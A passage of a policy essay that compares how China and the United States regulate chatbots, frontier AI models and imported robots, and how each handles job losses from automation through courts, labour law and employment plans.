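China's rules for chatbots grew out of an earlier register of recommendation algorithms, the programs that decide what people see on apps like Douyin. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the Cyberspace Administration proposed requiring developers of generative AI to guarantee that all their training data and output were true and accurate. No developer could do that for a model trained on billions of web pages. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how Chinese scholars published suggestions for softer wording while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, came out that July and was easier to comply with. The NDRC signed it second, after the Cyberspace Administration, so the agency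 responsible for economic growth also had a say.

The Interim Measures cover services that a developer offers to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, as nearly any chatbot could, the developer first applies to its provincial cyberspace office. The application includes a safety assessment, the user agreement, the developer's instructions to the people who labelled its training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Provincial officials test the service and send the file to Beijing, where the Cyberspace Administration makes the final decision.

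TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the technical requirements in February 2024. They list 31 risks, eight of which concern politics and public order, such as inciting people to overthrow the state. Nine concern discrimination, and the rest include theft of trade secrets, invasion of privacy and unreliable answers in fields like medicine. Reviewers read a random sample of at least 4,000 items of training data and must find at least 98 percent acceptable. Testers then ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable.

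TC260 also set two tests of which questions a chatbot refuses. The chatbot had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5 percent of a second set, which included ordinary questions about China's political system, history and culture. A developer therefore could not pass by building a chatbot that refused to discuss anything political. It had to discuss these subjects and give answers that officials accepted. A national standard with the same general approach replaced these requirements in November 2025.

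If the application succeeds, the Cyberspace Administration adds the service to a public list and gives it a number that the developer has to display. The developer can then offer the service throughout the mainland. A company that builds an app on someone else's registered model goes through a simpler registration with its province. Officials can still act after a service is registered. Singer and Sheehan report that teams from the Cyberspace Administration have audited companies, mainly to see how their models answer politically sensitive questions.

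The Interim Measures do not apply to organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public. A carmaker does not have to register an AI agent that schedules its welding line, but a bank has to register a chatbot that it puts on its website, so registration affects consumer products much more than factory automation. Registration also does not cover whether a product will replace workers, because Chinese officials deal with the job risks of AI projects separately.

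### What a place on the list is worth

Developers registered 64 services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, according to Singer and Sheehan. The total had passed 1,177 by early 2026, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. If the counts are comparable, registrations rose from about 20 a month in 2024 to about 60 a month afterwards. The later total may include apps that went through the simpler provincial process, which would make the real increase smaller.

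So the system does not keep most Chinese AI products off the market. Singer and Sheehan suggest that regulators have grown more confident that they can control what models output. They also point out that a chatbot talks to one person at a time, so a forbidden answer about Tiananmen does less damage than a social media post that millions share. But a list of successful applicants does not show how many developers failed, gave up or released a weaker product to be safe.

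China's rules restrict small and foreign developers most. A start-up has to write thousands of test questions and wait for approval from two levels of government before it can earn anything from the public. Under the 2024 requirements, a company that built a public service on another firm's model had to choose a registered one, which ruled out unregistered American models, including OpenAI's. This protected Chinese developers from their strongest competitors, whether or not officials intended it.

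Registration is also a form of endorsement. Cities' vouchers for AI models can be spent only on registered ones. If a registered chatbot embarrasses a state hospital, the manager who bought it can say that the regulator had accepted it. But officials test mainly whether a model's answers are safe and politically acceptable, so a firm deciding whether to automate its accounts learns little from registration about how well a model does bookkeeping.

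State-linked organisations make up a large share of the total, nearly a quarter, and the reason is less clear. State companies may find it easier to get through the process, or they may be launching chatbots to show progress on AI Plus.

### Trump's orders on AI models

The United States has no federal register of AI models. Agencies and courts can act after a release if a product breaks the law, for example by deceiving consumers. Even California, which passed one of the strictest state laws in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not require them to get approval before a release.

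President Trump considers rules like California's a threat to American leadership in AI. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. In it he set up the Justice Department task force that challenges state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. He singled out a Colorado law that requires companies to guard against discrimination when they use AI in decisions such as hiring. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill that would override many state AI laws, but not those on child safety.

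The order does not cancel any state law, so a company selling hiring software in Colorado still has to follow Colorado's law until Congress or a court overrides it. It helps sellers mainly by discouraging state legislators from passing new laws, which works only where they value the federal money or fear a lawsuit.

Frontier models raised a different problem in 2026, when some became very good at finding weaknesses in computer systems. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, security agencies must build a classified set of tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary scheme under which a developer can give the government access to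 such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations running critical infrastructure can fix their weaknesses early.

Suppose a developer finishes a covered model and wants to give it to several large banks on 1 October. It could let the government test the model from 1 September, or decline to take part. If the testers found that the model could break into hospital networks, they could warn the developer and help hospitals repair their software, but the order gives them no power to stop the release. The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, so the public might have to wait longer.

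The president also specified that this part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Congress could still create a licensing system. The order also gives developers no legal protection, because Trump included the usual clause that nobody can enforce it against the government in court.

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that Trump had cancelled a stricter version of the order more than a week earlier because he thought it could hurt American competitiveness. According to an unnamed source, David Sacks secured the shorter testing period and kept the scheme voluntary, while others wanted it to be mandatory. The US decision to keep testing voluntary was therefore a close one, made by a few people within weeks, and it could change as quickly.

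The next step was also voluntary. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that leading technology executives signed a separate accord on "SI" in September, around the time of a White House summit. Trump's order that day only made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred name for AI. A voluntary accord gives no official the power to refuse a product. It can still matter in court, because the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that breaks a public promise to consumers. The government is also a customer, so a developer that hopes for a defence contract might find it unwise to skip the testing.

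### The ban on new foreign-made mobile robots

The restriction on robots came from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and telecommunications. It can restrict them because robots usually contain Wi-Fi or other wireless equipment, and most devices that emit radio signals need FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell them.

The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019 requires the FCC to keep a "Covered List" of communications equipment that threatens national security. On 27 July 2026, a group of agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC a finding that foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" posed an unacceptable risk. The FCC (2026) concluded that the law required it to list them, and added them the next day. Listed equipment cannot receive a new authorisation, so sellers cannot bring new models to the American market.

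The US ban on new foreign-made mobile robots covers much more than humanoids, the focus of news reports such as AFP's *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad* (2026). The definition, reproduced in White & Case's *US Federal Communications Commission prohibits new foreign-made power inverters and mobile robots*, covers machines that move on the ground, can operate at a distance from a person, and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) with any docking station. They must also have a sensor, a network connection and software that controls movement, data collection or remote commands. Warehouse carts, delivery robots, robot dogs and many household robots fit this description.

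The ban should not cover robot arms bolted to a factory floor, but it probably covers warehouse robots that navigate on their own, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*. The furniture factory in Ohio should therefore still be able to buy a new Japanese welding arm. The definition also leaves out medical devices, drones and connected cars, some of which come under other rules.

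Whether a robot is "foreign-produced" depends on where the company makes it, not on who owns the company. The ban covers a robot that an American firm builds in Mexico, but may not cover one that a Chinese firm builds in Texas. To count as American, a robot must come from a US factory, and American parts must make up more than 65 percent of the cost of its components, rising to 75 percent for robots delivered from 2029. A robot with $20,000 of components, $12,000 of them American, is therefore foreign even if workers in Ohio assembled it. With $14,000 of American parts, it would count as American if delivered in 2028 but not in 2029.

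The law firms Morrison Foerster and Sidley disagree about how often this calculation matters. Morrison Foerster says that ordinary commercial products sold off the shelf do not have to meet the percentage. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) mentions no such exception and advises companies to do the calculation now. If Morrison Foerster is right, a company could import Chinese parts, assemble them in the United States and sell the finished products. But the exception applies to products that already sell in substantial quantities, so it is unclear how a new model could qualify.

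A foreign maker can ask the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, for an exemption. It must list the robot's components and their origins, disclose its owners and its directors' nationalities, and submit a plan with dates for making the product in the United States. According to Sidley, it must also say how many people it will hire, how much factory space it will add and how much it will invest. Applications close on 1 January 2028. Washington is trying to get factories by controlling access to American buyers, which costs the Treasury very little, whereas Liuzhou bought shares in UBTECH to get a robot factory.

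The department approved the first robots within six weeks. On 9 September the FCC (2026) exempted four models from Husqvarna, a Swedish company known for garden machinery. Morrison Foerster thinks an applicant that relies heavily on Chinese suppliers is very unlikely to succeed, even with a generous plan for an American factory.

The ban does not apply to robots that Americans already own or to models that the FCC authorised before 28 July. Makers can also keep updating the software on those models until at least the start of 2029. Changing the hardware is riskier because it may require a new authorisation. Warehouses can therefore keep buying their usual carts for now, but those carts will gradually become outdated. The FCC could later ban these models too. In June 2026 it banned the import and marketing of some older listed equipment that it had previously authorised.

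More surprisingly, the ban does not affect purchases by the federal government, according to the FCC's fact sheet (2026). A defence bill that the House of Representatives passed in July may close part of this gap, as it would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries, including China (Cleary Gottlieb, *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List*, 2026).

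### Talks instead of tariffs on factory machines

The October decision concerned the machines that the July ban had left out. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, after a Commerce Department investigation. The department began investigating robots and industrial machinery in September 2025. The machinery included computer-controlled machining centres, presses, industrial furnaces and laser cutters, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

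Trump signed a proclamation on 28 October 2026 accepting the department's finding that these imports threatened national security. He set no tariffs, according to Stan (2026) in *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says*. He told the commerce secretary and the trade representative to negotiate with whichever trading partners they chose and to update him within 180 days, by late April 2027. If the talks fail, he may impose tariffs, quotas or fees, or set up a programme to encourage investment in American production. The Taiwanese news site Yam reported that this was the third time in three months he had chosen talks after a Section 232 investigation, following those into wind turbines and commercial aircraft.

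Some imported machinery already faces a tariff. In April 2026, Trump set a temporary rate of 15 percent on fixed industrial machinery and power equipment as part of his duties on metal products. The White House's *Further Adjusting the Tariff Regimes for Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper* describes this as a reduced rate, since the tariff on other goods made mostly of these metals is 25 percent. If it applied to the full price of a $100,000 machine, the tariff would be $15,000, about four times what expensing saves the buyer. Customs officials' classification of a particular robot determines whether the tariff applies to it.

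### How import limits change the purchasing decision

Import limits raise r, the machine's yearly cost in the rule for when a firm automates. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a warehouse can rent a Chinese-made cart for $18,000 a year or an American-made one for $30,000. Financing adds $2,000 a year, and people could do the same work for $25,000. The warehouse rents the Chinese cart for a total of $20,000 and saves $5,000 a year.

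If a ban leaves only the American cart, the total cost rises to $32,000 and the warehouse keeps its workers. The government would then have to pay more than 23 percent of the American cart's rent for the warehouse to automate. A 25 percent tariff, passed on in full, would raise the Chinese cart's total to $24,500, so the warehouse would still automate but save only $500. At 50 percent, it would keep its workers.

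The effect depends on how many American makers there are. If dozens sold similar carts, competition would keep prices close to costs, and losing the Chinese supplier would matter less. Robert Little, former head of robotics strategy at the parts maker Novanta, told the trade press that the United States still makes few industrial robots, although FANUC, Yaskawa and Teradyne Robotics have announced expansions there. He was most worried about parts such as sensors, actuators (the motors and joints that move a robot) and precision gears. This is a particular problem for the July rule because robot makers need American parts to pass the 65 percent test.

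Supporters of the limits expect the higher price to be temporary. A protected market may persuade companies to build American factories, and their costs may fall with experience. If each doubling of total output cut the cost by 20 percent, as in the earlier UBTECH example, the American cart would become cheap enough for the warehouse once makers' total output reached about 2.3 times its current level. Industry representatives have taken the October proclamation as a sign of government support. Brendan Schulman of Boston Dynamics, which makes robot dogs and humanoids, said it strongly suggested that the government would support a domestic supply chain. But companies will build factories because of the ban only if they believe it will last, and the FCC narrowed its similar ban on foreign drones within two weeks.

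American buyers probably lose little at the moment from the ban on humanoids. At UBTECH's 2026 prices, a humanoid would have to work almost round the clock to pay for itself, even in China. Buyers are likely to lose more from the ban on wheeled warehouse robots, which are cheaper and already do useful work. The threat of a tariff on factory arms and presses could speed up automation for a while, because firms would have a reason to order before prices rise. Once imposed, the tariff would slow automation, and critics of the investigation warn that it would undermine Trump's goal of expanding American manufacturing.

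### The security case

The agencies behind the July ban fear that foreign intelligence services could use a robot's cameras and sensors to watch Americans, or take control of the machine remotely. Both risks are plausible for a device that moves around a building and depends on software updates from its maker. According to Sidley, the agencies cited a flaw, discovered in 2026, that exposed camera feeds and floor plans from thousands of household robots. The flaw shows that robots can leak sensitive data, but careless programming can cause such a leak without any foreign government's involvement.

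They also worry that a war or an export ban could cut off foreign robots and spare parts, and that American factories and warehouses that relied on them could stop working. Trump made a similar argument in October, saying that the country needs industrial machines to build aircraft, ships and munitions, and that American companies don't make enough of these machines. The Commerce Department's investigation also considered whether foreigners could "weaponize" the machines, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Department of Commerce Launches Section 232 Investigation*.

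The July ban fits the argument about supply better than the one about spying. Whether someone can hijack a robot depends mainly on who controls its software, but the test is based on where the robot is made and what its parts cost. A robot built in Ohio from American parts would pass even if a Chinese company had written its software, unless another rule blocked it. A robot made in Germany or Japan fails, though both countries are US allies. The Commerce Department's earlier rule on connected cars was more precise, targeting software and hardware linked to China or Russia. It gave manufacturers until model year 2027 or later to comply.

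A ban aimed at Chinese suppliers would have met most of the security concerns at a lower cost to American buyers. The agencies can answer that companies in allied countries may depend on Chinese parts, and that officials would struggle to check every robot's software. Exemptions could also let allied makers back into the market, as happened with Husqvarna. The broader ban makes more sense if the government also wants robot makers to move production to the United States, and its demands for hiring and investment plans suggest that it does.

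### Who can refuse a product, and who can appeal

| Product | Who can keep it off the market | When | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot in China | The Cyberspace Administration and its provincial offices | Before launch, and later if it breaks the rules | Revise and reapply; general administrative law also allows a review or lawsuit |
| General-purpose AI model in the US | No federal agency before release | Agencies and courts can act afterwards if it breaks the law | Defend itself in court |
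| New foreign-made mobile robot in the US | Security agencies, through the FCC's list | Before import | Apply to the Defense Department, whose decision is final; challenge the FCC in court |
| Imported factory arm in the US | The president, who can set quotas or tariffs | After a Section 232 investigation | Comment during the investigation; courts rarely intervene |

The Chinese chatbot developer and the foreign robot maker both need a decision from officials with wide discretion before they can sell anything new, and both have to reveal a lot about how they make their product. American AI developers face nothing comparable, although their data centres need permits that can take years.

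The two governments check different things, however. Chinese officials examine how each chatbot behaves, so a developer that fails can retrain the model and try again. The FCC excludes a whole category of robots because of where they come from, so a maker has to move production or persuade the Defense Department. Improving the robot's security does not lift the exclusion.

Appeals are easier to win in the United States, though not by much when national security is involved. The 2023 Chinese rules contain no special procedure for a developer whose application fails. The developer could ask for a review or sue under general administrative law, but the regulator it sued would also judge its next product. The Chinese camera maker Hikvision sued the FCC over the Covered List. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the listing of its cameras but ruled that the FCC had too broadly defined "critical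 infrastructure", where the restrictions applied. The foreign robot makers could bring a similar case, but they would have weaker grounds for challenging the July ban, because Congress left the security finding to agencies whose judgement courts seldom question.

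## What each government does when automation threatens jobs

Neither China's chatbot register nor the American ban on new foreign robots takes account of the workers a product might replace. Both governments deal with those workers mainly through labour law, unemployment insurance and training. In 2026 China's leaders also began telling officials to be careful about where they promote AI, which no American president has done.

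### What robots did to workers

*How do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2022) gives the most detailed estimate for China, using a survey that questioned the same people repeatedly between 2010 and 2016. International robot statistics show how many robots each Chinese industry uses but not where they are, so the economists inferred each city's exposure to robots from its mix of industries in 2000. If 10 percent of a city's workers made electronics and 5 percent made cars, and those industries later had 20 and 40 robots per thousand workers nationwide, the city's exposure would be 0.1 × 20 + 0.05 × 40, or 4 robots per thousand workers.

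A Chinese industry might buy robots because of something that also affects its workers, such as a sudden labour shortage. To allow for this, the economists used only the part of robot growth that they could predict from the same industries in nine European countries.

When a city's exposure to automation rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much exposure typically varied), employment fell by 7.5 percent and hourly wages by 9 percent. People who kept their jobs worked 14 percent longer, so their annual income hardly changed. The losses fell mostly on less educated workers, and were larger for men and for people who were middle-aged or older. Some older workers retired early, and younger ones took more technical training. Families kept up their spending by borrowing about 10 percent more.

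The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier version, *Is an Army of Robots Marching on Chinese Jobs?* (Giuntella and Wang, 2019), used different controls and estimated a 3 percent fall in employment, less than half the later figure.

The standard American estimate is in *Robots and Jobs* (2020), by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who developed the exposure measure that the Chinese study adapted. They found that between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of Americans with a job by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. The local effect, measured by comparing places that gained robots with places that didn't, was about twice as large, at 0.39 points for employment.

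The Chinese figure of 7.5 and the American figure of 0.2 aren't directly comparable. The Chinese figure is a percentage of the average employment rate, equal to about 6 percentage points, and it gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in robots. The American figure gives the effect of one more robot per thousand workers. If a standard deviation were 2 robots per thousand workers, the Chinese loss would be 3 points for each robot per thousand workers, almost eight times the local American loss. If it were 10 robots, the Chinese loss would be 0.6 points, about one and a half times the local American loss.

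Robots may also save jobs when a factory would otherwise lose its customers. In *Can Robotization Save Jobs from Slowbalization?*, Ma, Yu and Zhang (2025) studied Chinese cities in the same years, when growth in manufacturing exports fell from 30 percent a year to minus 7 percent. (Hong Ma, the first author, is not the Ma who studied robot subsidies.) They used customs records of imported robots, a more direct measure of which cities had them. For an average change in exports, employment growth was about 0.16 percentage points higher in a city with many robots (75th percentile) than in a city with few (25th percentile). Firms in robot-heavy cities sold more within China, which made up for some of the lost exports. The gains went disproportionately to educated workers, especially managers.

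The two Chinese results can both be true because Giuntella and colleagues estimated the overall effect of more robots on a city's workers, while Ma and colleagues asked whether robots reduced the harm from one particular shock. A factory that automates may cut half its staff and still employ more people than a rival that closes. The studies suggest that less educated workers lose from robots even where robots reduce the harm to the city as a whole. However, they cover industrial robots up to 2016, and AI software can replace office staff whose jobs those robots didn't threaten.

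### What Chinese judges decided about dismissal

A Chinese employer needs a legal reason to dismiss someone. One is a major change in the "objective circumstances" the contract was based on, if the change makes the contract impossible to carry out and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. Companies that replace staff with AI have tried to use this reason, as the Beijing company did in the case of Liu. An employer who dismisses someone on this ground owes about a month's pay for each year worked, plus a month's notice or another month's pay. If a court finds the dismissal illegal, the severance doubles.

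In April 2026 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court published a similar case about a worker whom reporters call Zhou Wei. Zhou had supervised quality checks on AI before the employer gave the work to AI and dismissed Zhou. *杭州某公司以AI为由裁员被判赔26万* (新闻日日睇, 2026) reports that the court awarded Zhou 261,695 yuan (about $39,000) because upgrading technology is a company's own decision, not an outside event. The dispute had lasted more than a year, and Zhou told China Youth Daily in May that the dismissal still made no sense.

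Guangzhou judge Chen Shiyuan explained the reasoning in more detail in China National Radio's *Judge Explains Why the Dismissal Was Illegal* (2026). A company had abolished a graphic designer's post after more than three years, saying AI could do the work, and created a new post for designers who handle whole projects. It paid the designer about 33,000 yuan in severance and 8,000 yuan in place of notice. The designer sued and won another 35,000 yuan, and the company lost its appeal.

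Chen said that courts must decide case by case whether AI has changed the circumstances enough. To count, the change must be unforeseeable, irresistible and outside the employer's reasonable control, and the job's function must have permanently disappeared. In this case, the company still needed designers. It couldn't prove that it had offered the new post or any training, and it had negotiated only about the payment.

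The rulings make replacing workers with AI more expensive but do not ban it. The designer's employer paid about 76,000 yuan, when a lawful dismissal would have cost 41,000. The difference was about four months of the designer's pay, so if software could do the whole job for almost nothing, the company would recover the penalty in about that time. A worker can ask for the job back instead of compensation, which would be a bigger obstacle, but someone who has spent a year in court against an employer may not want to return.

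Employers can also cut jobs lawfully. China's Labour Contract Law allows larger layoffs after "major technological innovation" if the company first tries to change the contracts, consults its staff and reports its plan to the labour authorities. A company can also leave posts empty when workers retire, and it can often let fixed-term contracts run out and pay ordinary severance. Most of these methods hurt job seekers more than people who already have jobs. Nie Riming of the Shanghai Institute of Finance and Law told the South China Morning Post that university graduates make up about 70 percent of China's unemployed young people.

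Chinese courts aren't bound by each other's decisions the way American courts are, so a court in another city could decide a similar case differently. *Surge in AI-related court cases* (Zhang, 2026) reports that growing numbers of AI disputes have led to calls for a clearer law, and that the State Council said in May it was working on one. Workers have taken little comfort from winning, according to *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (Pak, 2026). The push to adopt AI comes from the country's top leaders, and the economy is sluggish.

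### From the June plan to the October guidelines

The State Council issued a five-year employment plan on 17 June 2026. Huang (2026), in *China unveils ‘employment-first’ plan*, counts nine priority areas, including stable employment in labour-intensive industries and more service jobs. In the *15th Five-Year Plan for Implementing the Employment-First Strategy* (2026), the State Council tells officials to be cautious about policies that would clearly shrink employment, and to treat the number of jobs a project creates as an "important reference" when they plan investment. It wants a warning system for job losses from AI and says local governments with the means "may" set up reserve funds for employment emergencies. It also tells officials to press on with AI Plus.

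The State Council's General Office devoted a document to AI and jobs, *Opinions on Adapting to the Development of AI Technology* (2026), dated 16 October and published a week later. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) groups the document's 18 tasks into six areas. Most of the tasks concern creating jobs, training people and improving employment services. The passages that might slow automation are short. They call for using AI first in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill, and for officials to manage its "scope, intensity and pace" carefully in labour-intensive industries, to harm workers as little as possible.

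| Measure | Who acts | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| Job-risk assessment for AI projects that need market-access approval and could cost many jobs | The officials reviewing the project | They must do it, but a bad result does not oblige them to refuse |
| Job-risk assessment for other AI projects | Local officials | "In light of actual conditions" |
| Advance notice and help with new posts before AI is introduced on a large scale | Companies | Encouraged only, with no set notice period |
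| AI first in dangerous or understaffed jobs | Ministries and local governments | A priority, with no list of jobs |
| Caution in labour-intensive industries | Ministries and local governments | An instruction, with no limit or deadline |
| Retraining, job offers and unemployment benefits for displaced workers | Employment offices | Required under existing rules on who qualifies |

The assessment is the only new procedure that officials have to follow. The government uses market access rules to decide who may enter certain kinds of business, so the requirement would probably apply to a company that wants to run driverless taxis. A furniture factory buying a welding robot usually needs no such approval. Even for the taxis, the General Office tells agencies only to arrange help for the drivers. A city that found 5,000 drivers would lose their work could still promise them training and approve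 the project immediately.

The guidelines are not a law, so a worker can't sue a company for failing to give the advance notice they recommend. The General Office set no penalty for companies or officials who ignore them. Zhang and Fan (2026), in *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses*, note that the office also didn't say who will pay for the notice period, retraining or income support. Most of the work falls to local governments, and many of them are short of money.

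Chinese commentators disagree about how far the government should go. In a 2025 article, *Guiding AI to Create More and Better Jobs*, the economist Cai Fang argued that law and policy should steer developers away from aiming to replace labour. Wei Qijia, a researcher at a centre under the NDRC, wants to regulate "unnecessary" displacement that brings society no matching benefit, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). This resembles Acemoglu and his co-authors' argument about machines that save companies a little and cost workers a lot. But the General Office gave officials no way to identify projects that cause such displacement. A commentary in Beijing Daily (2026) took the more cautious view that workers should prepare earlier and AI should not slow down.

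### What Washington has done

No federal law stops an American company from replacing a worker with AI. Most private employees work at will, so an employer can dismiss them for any reason except those the law forbids, such as race or age, and owes no severance unless a contract promises it. The designer in Guangzhou received about nine months' pay after losing a job to AI, while a designer in Ohio with the same work history might receive only unemployment insurance, usually for up to 26 weeks.

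The main federal law on layoffs is the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988. It requires employers with at least 100 full-time workers to give 60 days' notice before they close a site or make a mass layoff. A mass layoff generally means laying off at least 500 people at a site, or at least 50 if they make up a third of its workforce. The same rules apply when AI causes the layoffs, so a company that replaces 60 of the 400 people in an office with AI agents does not have to give notice, because 60 is only 15 percent of the workforce.

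Unionised workers can get stronger protection. Employers usually have to negotiate with a union over how automation affects its members, and some unions, including those representing Hollywood writers and East and Gulf coast dockworkers, have won contract clauses that limit automation. But only about 6 percent of US private-sector workers belong to a union.

In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House proposed measures to help workers adapt, none of which restricts what employers do. It recommended giving AI skills priority in federal training programmes, letting employers pay for AI training tax-free, and creating a research hub in the Labor Department to study how AI affects jobs. It also suggested that the department use existing money to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI, and help states train workers at risk of losing theirs.

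The Labor Department has worked mostly on skills. In August 2025 it told states that they could spend federal training grants on teaching people to use AI, and in February 2026 it published a framework for what such courses should cover. The grants existed before AI became a concern and serve laid-off workers of all kinds. Those for dislocated workers came to about $1.1 billion in 2024, while full expensing costs an average of about $36 billion a year. Most of the equipment that expensing covers replaces nobody, but the gap still shows how little money there is for the workers whom the rest replaces.

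In the United States, the Trade Adjustment Assistance programme paid for training and longer income support for people who lost their jobs to imports. Its authority to accept new groups of workers lapsed in July 2022, and Congress never created an equivalent for workers displaced by machines.

### Bills and state laws

Several members of Congress have introduced bills since late 2025, though none had become law by early December 2026:

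- Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, want large companies and federal agencies to report layoffs caused by AI to the Labor Department every quarter.
- Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) announces an August bill against the threat of mass unemployment from AI.
- Sen. Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) describes a federal trust fund for workers and jobseekers. The companies that gain most from AI would pay for it.
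- Senator Ron Wyden's bill would set national minimum standards for unemployment insurance and cover more kinds of workers, according to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*.

Wyden's bill is the most specific about benefits, which could last 52 weeks once unemployment reaches 8.5 percent. That would help in a crisis, but it would do less if AI displaced one occupation while the rest of the economy stayed healthy. An accountant who lost a job when unemployment was at 5 percent, for example, could not draw the full 52 weeks. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

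Legislators also lack basic figures, and two senators, one from each party, are pressing for more data, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). The article also reports that experts think AI may change work tasks more than it causes mass unemployment. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) cites a count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements. Employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, up from 54,694 a year earlier, and these made up 21 percent of all announced cuts. But American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, and most of those losses are never announced. Companies may also blame AI because it sounds better to investors than falling sales.

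States have gone further than Congress, mainly by asking for information. Three now require companies to disclose when AI is behind a layoff, according to Giella. New York added a question about automation to its layoff notice form in March 2025. Bloomberg reported that summer that no company had answered yes in the hundreds of notices filed since then, though companies have little reason to do so if nobody checks their answers.

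A few state laws limit replacing workers with automation in narrow fields. New York forbids state agencies from using automated decision systems in ways that displace their own employees. California requires a qualified person to teach each community college course. Illinois banned AI therapy to protect patients, and the ban also protects therapists' jobs. California's legislature passed bills requiring a human driver in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. The Justice Department's task force on state AI laws could challenge rules of this kind, though ordinary labour rules such as layoff notices would probably be harder to challenge.

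### Blame for a policy, and the power to change it

Xi Jinping called for a "robot revolution" in 2014, cities subsidized robots, and the State Council has since set targets for AI. If a textile worker loses a job to a machine the city subsidized, the government can't easily deny its role. An American president can more plausibly say that the employer chose the machine, even though tax expensing lowered its cost.

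Some evidence supports this explanation of why Beijing wrote its guidelines. Giuntella and Wang found that labour strikes and protests increased more in Chinese provinces with greater exposure to robots, mainly because of disputes over layoffs and wages. They also found that job losses were concentrated in the state-owned sector, where the government is the employer. A Renmin University professor warned in China Education Daily (2026) that uncontrolled replacement by AI would cause unemployment that society could not bear, and strong resistance to development. On this view, caution about jobs helps prevent a backlash against the AI programme.

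But strikers are usually angry with their employer, and the protest data do not record whom they blamed. The Communist Party also worried about unemployment long before it promoted AI, because it sees jobs as essential to social stability. It might have issued similar guidelines if companies had adopted AI without government encouragement. American politicians also face pressure over AI layoffs, as the bills in Congress show, although Washington did much less to cause the layoffs. Official endorsement of AI probably adds to the pressure on a government, but it is not the only source of that pressure.

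If automation threatens jobs, Beijing can narrow its endorsement of AI without a vote, and Chinese cities can redirect their equipment subsidies the same way. A US president who had second thoughts could change the wording of a plan but would need Congress to change the tax code.

So far Beijing has changed its language on automation more than its subsidies. In the October guidelines, the General Office did not tell cities to stop subsidising machines in labour-intensive industries. A Guangzhou clothing factory that qualifies for a 20 percent subsidy can presumably still get it while officials "carefully manage" the pace of automation in its industry.

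### Growth against caution in a Chinese city

Local officials may ignore the warning. Two days before the guidelines appeared, the central offices of the Party and the State Council again called for AI Plus to be carried out in full, according to a headline in National Business Daily. AI Plus has numerical targets, unlike the call for caution. Officials can also show their superiors a new automated factory more easily than jobs saved by a slower rollout.

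However, employment has numerical targets too. China created 10.52 million new urban jobs in the first nine months of 2026, or 87.7 percent of its annual target, according to Xinhua's *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026). Serious unrest can also ruin an official's career. Maria Edin's *State Capacity and Local Agent Control in China* (2003), a study of how the Party evaluates local leaders, describes how some targets, including social order, had "veto power". An official who failed one could lose credit for everything else. The October guidelines place job losses from AI within the existing system for preventing large-scale unemployment, which makes it riskier for a mayor to be unprepared for them.

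These incentives should make officials careful about visible job losses. Suppose one textile company plans to dismiss 2,000 workers in a month, while 200 smaller firms in the same city each decide not to replace 10 people who retire or leave. The city loses 2,000 jobs in each case. The mayor will hear about the textile company at once and may ask it to spread out the cuts or move people to other work. The smaller firms face no protests or court cases because they haven't dismissed anyone, and the city can report higher AI use and no mass layoffs.

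If that is how officials respond, the guidelines will change how workers are displaced more than how many are. The first effects would be fewer large layoffs and weaker hiring, and the weaker hiring would mostly hurt young people and migrant workers who do not yet have jobs. The General Office plans a special survey of how AI creates and replaces jobs, which could detect this pattern if it counts the posts that companies leave empty as well as the people they dismiss.

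## How much each country has automated, and how much policy explains

Judging whether official support has changed output or jobs requires knowing how much work is automated. Robot makers count factory robots fairly reliably. AI software use is harder to measure, and published estimates for China range from 15 percent to more than 80 percent.

### Five times as many robots

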